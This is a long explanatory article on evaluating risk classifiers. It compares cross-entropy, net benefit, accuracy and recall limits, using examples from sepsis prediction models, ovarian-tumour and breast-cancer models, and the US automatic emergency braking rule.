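A different model is best on each measure. The logistic regression with density has the best AUC, the ordinary boosted trees have the best cross-entropy by a small margin, and the tuned trees are best within the range of thresholds at which doctors would make the decision. The tuned trees have by far the worst ordinary cross-entropy because their losses rise steeply at higher thresholds, which nobody proposes for tamoxifen. According to Flores and colleagues, the tuned trees remain best within the range even with moderate changes to its limits.

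For this decision, three of the four models are worse than using no model and offering tamoxifen to every woman, and the tuned trees are only slightly better. The range-limited figures are totals over a range 0.61 wide in log-odds, so the average loss per woman is about 0.025 for the first three models and 0.020 for the tuned trees. Offering tamoxifen to every woman would give an average loss of at most 0.023, however common breast cancer is in the data.

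A model that flagged nobody would have a cost of about 0.025 at a prevalence of 2.6%. The first three models probably give most women a risk below the whole range. If so, recalibration might help these models as much as the special training helped the trees. It might especially help the logistic regression with density, which ranks the women slightly better. The example still shows that ordinary cross-entropy can put the most useful of four candidates last, but it comes from one data set, with AUCs near 0.6 and no error bars on the scores.

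### An ovarian-tumour model before and after recalibration

Van Calster and colleagues applied many measures to ADNEX, the model for planning surgery on ovarian tumours. Its developers trained it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than ADNEX predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model by Platt scaling and scored both versions at a threshold of 10%, where K is 9.

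| | Original | Recalibrated | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | -370 | -337 | Recalibrated |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 | Recalibrated |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 | Tie |
| Recall | 0.954 | 0.984 | Recalibrated |
| Precision | 0.716 | 0.614 | Original |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 | Original |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 | Original |
| Matthews correlation | 0.625 | 0.480 | Original |
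| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 | Recalibrated, barely |

The log-likelihood is the summed cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so cross-entropy fell from 0.414 to 0.377 per woman. (The preprint also has a row for log loss, which misprints 337 as 377.)

Recalibration reduced missed cancers from 20 to 7 but increased false alarms from 164 to 269. A team that chose by accuracy or F1 would keep the original version and miss 13 more cancers in these women.

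Whether that would be a bad choice depends closely on K. For each additional cancer detected, about 8.1 more women (105/13) were flagged for advanced surgery they didn't need. That is just under the nine that a 10% threshold allows, so net benefit hardly changed. With each missed cancer counted as nine false alarms, the total fell from 164 + 9 × 20 = 344 to 269 + 9 × 7 = 332.

Recall rose because recalibration made the 10% threshold correspond to a real risk of about 10%. Adding the estimated correction of 0.81 to the log-odds turns an original prediction of 10% into a risk of about 20%. Surgeons who applied a 10% threshold to the original output would therefore have acted only at a real risk of about 20%, as if a missed cancer were only four times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery. After recalibration, the model also flags women with real risks between 10% and 20%. Most of them have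 benign tumours, so accuracy falls even though the decisions now match the stated K.

A team could have got much the same result by moving the threshold. The review also reports the lowest expected cost each version can reach at any threshold. This was 0.355 per woman for both versions, at a threshold of 6% for the original and 15% for the recalibrated one. For 894 women the total is about 317, slightly lower than for either version at 10%, though a threshold chosen on the test data will always look somewhat better than it is.

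This comparison shows most clearly which measures respond to which change, because only the probabilities differ. It provides little evidence about rare events, since nearly half of the women had cancer. Van Calster and colleagues also fitted and scored the correction on the same 894 women. The gain in net benefit equals between one and two more detected cancers in the whole group, far less than the sampling uncertainty in either net benefit figure.

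### Where accuracy was the misleading measure

In the sepsis, lymph-node and breast-cancer examples, a team with a high K would choose the wrong model if it chose by cross-entropy. In other comparisons, cross-entropy reveals a weakness that accuracy does not.

Liu and colleagues trained a decision tree and a random forest on a public data set of 1,728 cars in four classes, and averaged the results over five splits of the data. The tree was slightly more accurate than the forest (0.917 against 0.904), but its cross-entropy was much higher (3.00 against 0.335). Liu and colleagues attribute the higher cross-entropy to the tree's extreme overconfidence in its wrong predictions.

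Much of that gap appears to come from how the software handles probabilities of zero. The tree misclassified 8.33% of cases, and its cross-entropy of 3.0035 is about 36 times that error rate. An error adds a penalty of about 36 when the model gives the true class a probability of zero and the software replaces the zero with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. The tree's cross-entropy therefore appears to be its error rate times a constant. With 1% in place of each zero, it would be about 0.41, still higher than the forest's, but only slightly.

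The forest has a more practical advantage for safety work. If a model gives only probabilities of 0% and 100%, every threshold in between flags the same cases, so a team that considers misses worse than false alarms can't lower the threshold to reduce misses.

*Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026), a study of bridge inspections, reports that some ways of scaling the input data tied on accuracy even though their cross-entropy differed about tenfold.

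The measure doesn't always affect which model is chosen, and some examples that seem to show a reversal contain only one model. Liu and colleagues, for instance, report a recall of 0.948, an F1 of 0.953 and an F2 of 0.950 for a random forest on a data set of breast tumours. They present F2 as the more suitable score because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. But F1 and F2 are nearly the same when precision and recall are this close, and the example has no second model to compare.

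In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, the statistician Frank Harrell simulated 400 people, 57% of them with the event, using a formula in which age and sex both strongly affect the risk. He then fitted four logistic regressions, using age, sex, both or neither. Age and sex were both important according to the likelihood and the AUC, but the model using age alone had the highest accuracy. Predicting the event for everyone was 57.3% accurate, only slightly below the model using sex alone.

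In a sample of 400, a few people near the 50% threshold can change how the models rank. Harrell objects to this sensitivity to tiny changes near the threshold. The example is a single simulated sample, so it shows how the ranking can change but not how often it does.

### What researchers report in practice

In their survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences, Flores and colleagues found that habits differ between fields. ICML covers machine learning in general, FAccT covers fairness and accountability, and CHIL covers health. Among the papers that evaluated binary classifiers, the shares were:

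- Accuracy: 55.8% at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL.
- AUC: 78.8% at CHIL, where it was the most common measure.
- Area under the precision-recall curve: 8.7% at ICML, 2.9% at FAccT and 27.7% at CHIL.

Proper scores for probabilities were rare. According to one passage of the paper, the Brier score was used less than 15% of the time and cross-entropy less than 5%. According to another, proper scores were used less than 15% of the time overall and less than 5% at ICML. Either way, most researchers who train a classifier on cross-entropy evaluate it with a different measure.

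A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read all the papers. A stronger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reread those on binary classifiers and confirmed the main pattern. People checked only a handful of the papers. They found the counts for accuracy and the two areas reliable, but sometimes found it hard to tell whether a paper used precision and recall as measures or only mentioned them. The survey also counts what researchers report, and those who report accuracy may have chosen their model in another way.

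Flores and colleagues argue that these habits don't fit how people use classifiers, because in most applications people can decide each case separately and the threshold is uncertain. The second reading of the papers gave a similar result, but they left it out of their summary because that reading required more complicated judgement from the language model.

### The review of 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues used ADNEX to illustrate a wider review, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They apply two tests to each of 32 measures:

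1. Is the measure proper?
2. Does it either describe statistical performance alone or account correctly for the harm of each error, without mixing the two?

Seventeen measures pass both tests, including cross-entropy, the Brier score, the AUC and net benefit. Fourteen pass just one, and F1 is the only measure that fails both.

Accuracy and recall fail the first test at most thresholds that doctors would use. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a patient's true risk is 20%. A model that correctly predicts 20% flags the patient, which accuracy counts as an error four times out of five. Accuracy therefore favors a model that wrongly predicts 5% and doesn't flag the patient. Recall has the opposite fault, because exaggerating every risk can raise a model's recall but never lower it.

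For every medical prediction model, the review recommends the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with its decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. Researchers may add recall with specificity, or precision with negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who don't have the event), but only as description.

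A team whose main fear is a missed event can still follow this advice not to choose a model by recall alone, because net benefit falls with every miss. The plot of predicted risks also shows more about the misses than recall does. For sepsis model A, it would show that all 40 missed cases had predicted risks far below any threshold the hospital might reasonably adopt.

Passing both tests doesn't settle which measure should choose the model, because cross-entropy and net benefit both pass and can still disagree.

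### Should a proper score or a decision measure choose the model?

Harrell argues that a model should be judged by its predicted probabilities. He considers the logarithmic score in a sense the gold standard, but he more often uses the Brier score because it is easier to interpret. He regards recall and specificity as one-sided versions of accuracy that share its faults.

Hoessly (2025) takes a similar view in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*. The Brier score measures how close the predictions are to the true probabilities. Researchers can then derive decisions from the predictions and evaluate those separately, for example by net benefit. Hoessly argues that this second evaluation measures a different quality, so a disagreement between the two doesn't make the Brier score wrong.

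Hoessly also describes a case that shows the limits of the first step. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a prediction of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%. Yet many people would find 25% the better warning. At a threshold of 5%, it also leads to the right decision, while a prediction of 0% could lead to a miss. Cross-entropy favors the 25% prediction, with an expected loss of about 0.40, compared with an infinite loss for 0%.

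Assel and colleagues agree that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions independently of any clinical situation, and they use it themselves in the early stages of developing a model. They object to using it to decide whether a hospital should adopt a model, or which of two competing models it should adopt. They add that asking for a threshold isn't much of a burden, because anyone using the model has to weigh the two kinds of error anyway. A doctor can't act on a predicted risk of infection without some view on how harmful an untreated infection is compared with unnecessary antibiotics.

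That reply is strong for a hospital choosing a model for its own wards, but weaker for a group that publishes a model for many hospitals and may not know their thresholds. Flores and colleagues offer the range-limited scores for such cases. On the two lymph-node tests, a threshold range of 5% to 20% was enough to reverse the Brier score's ranking.

Even a score limited to a range of thresholds can hide the fact that the better option changes within that range. Flagging everyone scores worse than the high-specificity test (0.20 against 0.18), although it has the higher net benefit at 5% (0.16 against 0.10) and at 10% (0.11 against 0.10). At 20% its net benefit drops to zero, compared with 0.09 for the test, and this shortfall outweighs its advantage at the lower thresholds in the average. A hospital whose threshold is near 5% should look at the net benefit curve around that point.

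The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. They all want models to produce probabilities, and none of them would choose a safety model by its accuracy at a 50% threshold. Hoessly and Van Calster et al. also warn against comparing scores from different populations. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that overstated every risk of osteoporosis by 10 percentage points had a typical Brier score of 0.064, while a model that gave each person's true probability of smoking scored 0.168. The osteoporosis model gets the lower, better score only because osteoporosis is rarer and easier to predict.

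Researchers differ on which measure should decide the final choice. Van Calster and colleagues consider overall scores such as cross-entropy optional for judging a single model but more useful for comparing several, which lends some support to choosing by proper scores. For a team that knows its K, the case for net benefit is still stronger, because net benefit evaluates the decisions the team will make. That case rests on arithmetic and the stated K, though. None of these comparisons followed patients to see whether hospitals that chose models by net benefit had better outcomes.

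Some researchers have tried to combine both aims in one score. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) studies versions of the Brier score and cross-entropy that add a penalty whenever the most probable class is wrong. With a large enough penalty, every correct classification scores better than every incorrect one, and the score remains strictly proper. In tests with ten classes, models chosen with larger penalties had a higher average F1 across classes, but the gain was indistinguishable from noise, and it didn't appear in a test with 47 classes. With two classes, the most probable class changes at 50%, so the penalty would apply at K = 1 and wouldn't help a hospital that acts at 5%.

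## Setting and testing a limit on missed events in hospitals and cars

A team that can't choose a value for K, the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss, can limit misses directly. It sets a minimum recall, rejects every combination of model and threshold that falls short, and picks the remaining one with the fewest false alarms. Researchers call this Neyman-Pearson classification, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Their 1933 theory of hypothesis tests caps the probability of one type of error and then minimises the probability of the other. Papers on the method usually call a miss a type I error and a false alarm a type II error, the opposite of medical usage.

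At a threshold of 5%, model A catches 60% of the sepsis patients in the test with 2 false alarms, C catches 80% with 20, and B catches 95% with 505. The hospital would therefore choose C if it required a recall of at least 75%, B if it required at least 90%, and A only if it accepted 60% or less.

If a team knows the true probabilities, the best rule that meets a minimum recall is again to flag every case whose probability is above some threshold. The team sets this threshold using the model's scores for past events rather than the harm each type of error causes. The scores only have to rank cases well, so the method also works with uncalibrated models.

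### Setting the threshold from held-out events

A threshold that gives 95% recall on a sample of events will often give lower recall on future events. If developers keep 100 events out of training and lower the threshold until the model flags 95 of them, that threshold has about a 62% chance of missing more than 5% of all future events. In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), this kind of matching the limit on a sample failed to keep the true error rate within it.

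The same paper proposes a procedure that leaves a margin for chance. It works with any method that produces scores, including logistic regression and random forests. Rewritten for events and misses, the steps are:

1. Set some events aside, and train the model on the remaining events and the non-events.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.
3. Score the n held-out events and sort them from lowest to highest.
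4. For each position r in the list, calculate the chance that a threshold at the r-th lowest score has a true miss rate above α.
5. Use the highest position for which this chance is at most δ.

Step 4 needs only the binomial distribution. Picture the score below which exactly a share α of all events fall. The threshold lies above that score only if fewer than r of the held-out events scored below it. Each event does so with probability α, so the chance of breaking the limit is

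P(fewer than r of n events fall below) = sum over j from 0 to r - 1 of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 - α)^(n - j).

If the threshold is the lowest score among the held-out events, r is 1 and the sum reduces to (1 - α)^n. When α and δ are both 5%, 0.95^n must be at most 0.05. It is 0.0510 with 58 events and 0.0485 with 59, so the team needs at least 59 held-out events.

With fewer events, even using the lowest score as the threshold gives too little assurance, and the team must find more events, relax the limit or flag everyone. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that this minimum applies to the held-out events, not the training data. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets both α and δ to 10% by default, which requires only 22 events.

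More held-out events allow a higher threshold, and so fewer false alarms, for the same guarantee:

| Held-out events | Most that may fall below the threshold | Miss rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 124 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 2.2% |
| 311 | 9 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

Models that give many cases the same score can do badly under this procedure. With 100 events, the limit allows only one to fall below the threshold, but B gives all five of its missed patients a score of 0.05%. The threshold therefore has to drop to 0.05%, and the hospital flags all 10,000 patients.

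### A limit that holds only on average

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It limits the average miss rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a fresh sample of held-out events. For a yes-or-no miss, the team uses the highest threshold at which

(held-out events missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 counts the next event as a miss. For a limit of 5%, 19 events are enough, because 1/20 is 5%. But if the threshold is set at the lowest of the 19 scores, the true miss rate is above 5% in 0.95^19, or 38%, of repetitions.

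With 100 held-out events and a limit of 5%, three ways of setting the threshold compare as follows:

| Method | Held-out events below the threshold | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match 5% on the sample | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Neyman-Pearson, δ = 5% | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

An average guarantee may be enough for a company that sets thresholds separately for hundreds of hospitals and cares about the total number of misses. A single hospital sets its threshold once and depends on that one threshold, so the Neyman-Pearson guarantee suits it better. Conformal risk control can also limit partial failures, such as the share of a pedestrian's outline that a camera system fails to mark, if the loss has a known maximum and never rises as the threshold drops.

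### What a small test can prove

The same arithmetic applies to a finished model with a fixed threshold. Suppose it catches 95% of the events in a test. The range of true recall compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, depends on the number of events:

| Events caught | Range for the true recall |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 93.5% to 96.3% |

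The non-events don't narrow the range for recall. A test on 10,000 patients with 100 events among them estimates recall no more precisely than a test on those 100 alone.

To see whether a model meets a minimum recall, the team needs only the lower end of the range, and can put the whole 5% risk of error there:

| | Recall on the test | Lowest recall compatible with the test | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
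| A | 60% | 51% | 2 |
| B | 95% | 89.8% | 505 |
| C | 80% | 72% | 20 |

C no longer meets a minimum recall of 75%, and B falls just short of 90%. A hospital that wants to be 95% confident that recall is at least 90% would have to flag every patient or collect more cases.

Stricter limits take many more cases to test. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of events, a team needs 299 events with no misses, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. At a prevalence of 1%, that takes about 30,000 cases. If the model misses one event, the team needs 473 events, or about 47,000 cases.

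Even a good detector will often fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 events. A developer who expects to pass needs either a detector with a miss rate far below the limit or a much larger test.

These numbers also assume independent events. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one video frame because of a dark coat, it will probably miss them in the next frame too. Ten pedestrians filmed for 30 frames each are therefore much closer to 10 independent events than to 300.

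### Many candidate models and changing cases

When a team tests many models on the same events, it is more likely that at least one model over the limit will pass by chance. Suppose 20 models each have a true miss rate just above 5%, and the team tests them on 59 events. Each model has a nearly 5% chance of missing none of the events. If the models' misses were independent, the chance that at least one model missed none would be 63%. Models trained on the same data tend to miss the same events, which lowers this figure, but the team can't easily tell by how much.

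Setting a separate threshold for each model doesn't solve the problem. If a model's threshold happens to be too high, the model produces fewer false alarms, so a team that picks the model with the fewest false alarms will tend to pick one whose threshold is too high.

The simplest remedy is to choose the model on one set of events and set its threshold on another. If events are too scarce for that, the team can divide δ by the number of candidates. With 20 models, each must then meet the limit with a 0.25% chance of error, which takes 117 events instead of 59. For the three sepsis models, dividing δ by three lowers the recall that the test supports to 49% for A, 88% for B and 70% for C.

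A recall limit remains reliable when only the prevalence changes, because recall depends on events alone. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows this with scores that follow two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. A rule that minimises total errors misses 16% of events when the classes are equally common. When events are half as common as non-events, minimising total errors requires a different threshold, which misses 25.7% of events. A rule that limits misses to 5% of events keeps the same threshold and miss rate in both cases, though its false-alarm rate is 36%. Precision still drops as events become rarer.

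A classifier may exceed the limit on missed events if the mix of events changes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model caught 62% of sepsis cases at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. At the same threshold, it caught 67% of cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. If the cases had been split equally among the study's three age groups, overall recall would have been 54%. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 23% to 49%.

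Wong and colleagues tested the same model at four other health systems and think it is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside the hospital. At Michigan, where the model ranked patients least accurately, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. A threshold set at one hospital therefore can't guarantee the same recall at another, however many events were used to set it.

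### The objection from decision theory

Van Calster and colleagues object to the partial ROC area, which sets a limit on one error, and their objection applies to any minimum recall. They see "no decision-analytic basis" for the approach, because the threshold that achieves at least 90% sensitivity, for example, can vary greatly with the specificity and the prevalence. They concede that this minimum sounds reasonable when doctors want to find at least 90% of cancers.

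A fixed minimum recall can select the wrong model if the event becomes rarer, as the sepsis models show. B now raises about 32 more false alarms than C for each extra event it catches. If sepsis became ten times rarer and both models kept their recall and false-alarm rates, B would catch 1.5 more events than C for about 490 more false alarms, or about 325 for each extra event. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms should pick B now and switch to C if sepsis becomes that rare, but a minimum of 90% on the measured recall selects B in both cases.

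The usual argument for a fixed minimum detection rate is that regulators and engineers often can't put a number on the harm. A hospital can ask its own doctors how many needless visits they would accept, but a regulator sets one rule for every carmaker and every road, and the people who benefit from braking aren't always the ones it endangers. A manufacturer can also demonstrate that it meets a required detection rate, and an outsider can check.

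Testing matters especially for software that learns. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), engineers from aviation, rail and car companies note that a learned component's behavior is determined mostly by data rather than by instructions, as in ordinary software. An inspector therefore can't read the program to find out which pedestrians the component will miss.

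This defence has limits, because US regulators routinely put a money value on deaths that a rule would prevent. The obstacle is often a lack of data on how frequently false alarms happen and whom they hurt, and a minimum recall is then a sensible stopgap. The team should still work out how many extra false alarms come with the last few detections, since people who can't name an exact K may agree that 325 false alarms per detection is too many.

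### Sepsis alerts in practice

In hospitals, both missed events and false alarms can harm patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A false alarm takes up staff time and can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which carry a risk of allergic reactions and resistant infections.

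The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the most widely used machine-learning model in health care, according to Dutta and colleagues. It updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic released a second version in 2022 after the original performed poorly in independent tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the original caught only 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients.

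The following results count each hospital encounter once, however many alerts it produced. An encounter can be an admission or just an emergency visit.

| Version and place | Alert threshold | Recall | Precision | Encounters flagged per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, earlier research | Standard | 33% | 12% | 8.3 |
| Second, Michigan | 14 | 60% | 13% | 7.7 |
| Second, Oregon | 29 | 60% | 26% | 3.8 |
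| Second, Emory | 37 | 60% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Second, MetroHealth | 35 | 60% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Second, Mass General Brigham | 9 | 82% | 11% | 8.7 |
| Second, Tufts | 25 | 62% | 15% | 6.9 |

The second version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues found that, at a recall of 60%, the first version had a precision of 7% to 14% at their four sites, and the second had a precision of 13% to 26%. But even at a precision of 26%, about three of every four flagged patients don't have sepsis.

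At Michigan, these rates correspond to about 50 flagged encounters a day, about 7 of them with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, a threshold of 9 would have flagged about 250 encounters a day, about 29 of them with sepsis. The model ran silently there, so staff never saw these alerts.

None of these hospitals is close to the 95% recall in the earlier examples. Wong and colleagues fixed recall at 60% to compare sites. They describe this as simulating a highly sensitive threshold, although it misses 40% of cases. Dutta and colleagues planned to examine thresholds that included one with at least 80% recall. Epic recommended a score of 25 for initial evaluation at Tufts, but leaves each health system to choose its own threshold. Hospitals seem to limit the number of alerts and accept the recall that results.

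The definition of sepsis adds much more uncertainty here than sampling error does. With 5,832 sepsis cases, Dutta and colleagues could estimate recall to within about one or two percentage points. Those cases met their main definition, Sepsis-3, which is common in research. The same encounters included only 2,366 cases under the definition used for US hospital quality reports. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the quality-report definition and 0.85 under a third definition, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. A minimum recall therefore means little without a definition of the event.

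Recall also depends on which events the test leaves out. The second version can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model could score them. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower recall there from 60% to 42%. That would judge the model too harshly, because the study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so staff already suspected an infection. But a hospital should expect the alarm to catch fewer than 60% of all its sepsis patients.

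### Alarm fatigue

The model rescores every patient throughout their stay, so a nurse can get repeated alerts for the same patient. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. Measured this way, precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%. False alerts rose from 6 to 24 for each true one, which they consider probably unsustainable in routine care. Using a 12-hour window, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case.

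Counting once per encounter is reasonable if an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. If each alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the hourly count is closer to what staff experience.

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding. This alarm fatigue can outweigh the benefit of higher recall. Suppose nurses answer 95% of alerts from a model with a recall of 60%, but only 65% of the more frequent alerts from a model with a recall of 82%. If they ignore alerts at random, they reach 57% of sepsis patients with the first model and 53% with the second. These response rates are invented, and the Epic studies didn't measure real ones, but a hospital can calculate its own from its alert records.

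Many hospitals reduce the load by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found far fewer alerts, but precision remained low. At Tufts, muting lowered the average AUC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that patients who develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and the mute then blocks the alerts that would have come just before the sepsis began. A team that plans to mute alerts should measure recall with the muting in place.

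None of the three studies shows whether the alerts save lives. Clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Tufts didn't see the model's alerts, and Wong and colleagues didn't set out to measure deaths.

### Automatic emergency braking

In a car, software acts on the flag without waiting for a person, so a false alarm can cause a crash just as a miss can.

The US rule puts a limit on each error but treats them very differently. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires cars and light trucks to pass a series of track tests with dummy vehicles and pedestrians, including these:

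| Scene | Speed of the tested car | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead, driver doesn't brake | 10 to 80 km/h | No contact |
| Stopped car ahead, driver brakes after the warning | 70 to 100 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing from the right, in daylight or darkness | 10 to 60 km/h | No contact |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars, in daylight | 10 to 50 km/h | No contact |
| Adult walking along the road, in daylight or darkness | 10 to 65 km/h | No contact |
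| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of extra braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of extra braking |

The last two scenes test for false activation. One uses a steel plate, which can return a strong radar echo. In the other, two cars stand 4.5 metres apart, leaving room for the tested car to drive between them. Braking at 0.25 g for one second would slow a car from 80 to about 71 km/h, so the rule permits mild but noticeable braking, not an emergency stop.

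No contact means a recall of 100% in the tests, but the tests don't measure recall on the road. If the runs were a random sample of real emergencies, 59 without contact would show with 95% confidence that the car misses no more than 5% of such emergencies. But they are staged on a dry track, without rain, fog or a low sun ahead. The tester may choose any speed in each range, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to design for the test alone but doesn't make the scenes representative.

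The false-activation tests provide even less evidence. By the same arithmetic as for misses, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 km of ordinary driving without a needless stop to show that such stops happen less than once per 100,000 km. Neither test scene includes a bridge, so a car that braked for shadows under bridges once a week could pass both.

So the rule resembles Neyman-Pearson classification in its strict limit on misses, but it lets manufacturers decide how much to reduce false alarms beyond those from two known causes. Manufacturers have their own reasons to reduce them, since drivers complain about needless braking and may sue after a crash. Drivers can't tune out false alarms as nurses do, and the rule bars manufacturers from offering an off switch, with a few exceptions such as towing. The ban keeps alarm fatigue from lowering recall, but it also leaves drivers unable to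 stop a faulty system from braking.

### The dispute over the braking deadline

As of August 2026, the rule was due to apply to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. The agency is still inviting comments on the proposal, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final.

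Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The dispute is about how well it must work. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, NHTSA found that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

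The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety says the delay "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Every year of delay means more new cars that don't have to meet the limit on misses.

Carmakers have argued that the limit will cause more false positives, as Boigon (2024) reported soon after the rule came out in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*. The warning is plausible because a system that must stop for a pedestrian in the dark at 60 km/h has to start braking early, often on weak evidence. But it is a prediction from the companies that would have to pay for better sensors, and better sensors could reduce both errors.

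NHTSA is now asking the public and the industry for data on false-positive braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. With that data, it could estimate how many needless stops and resulting injuries the stricter limit would cause for each collision it prevents.
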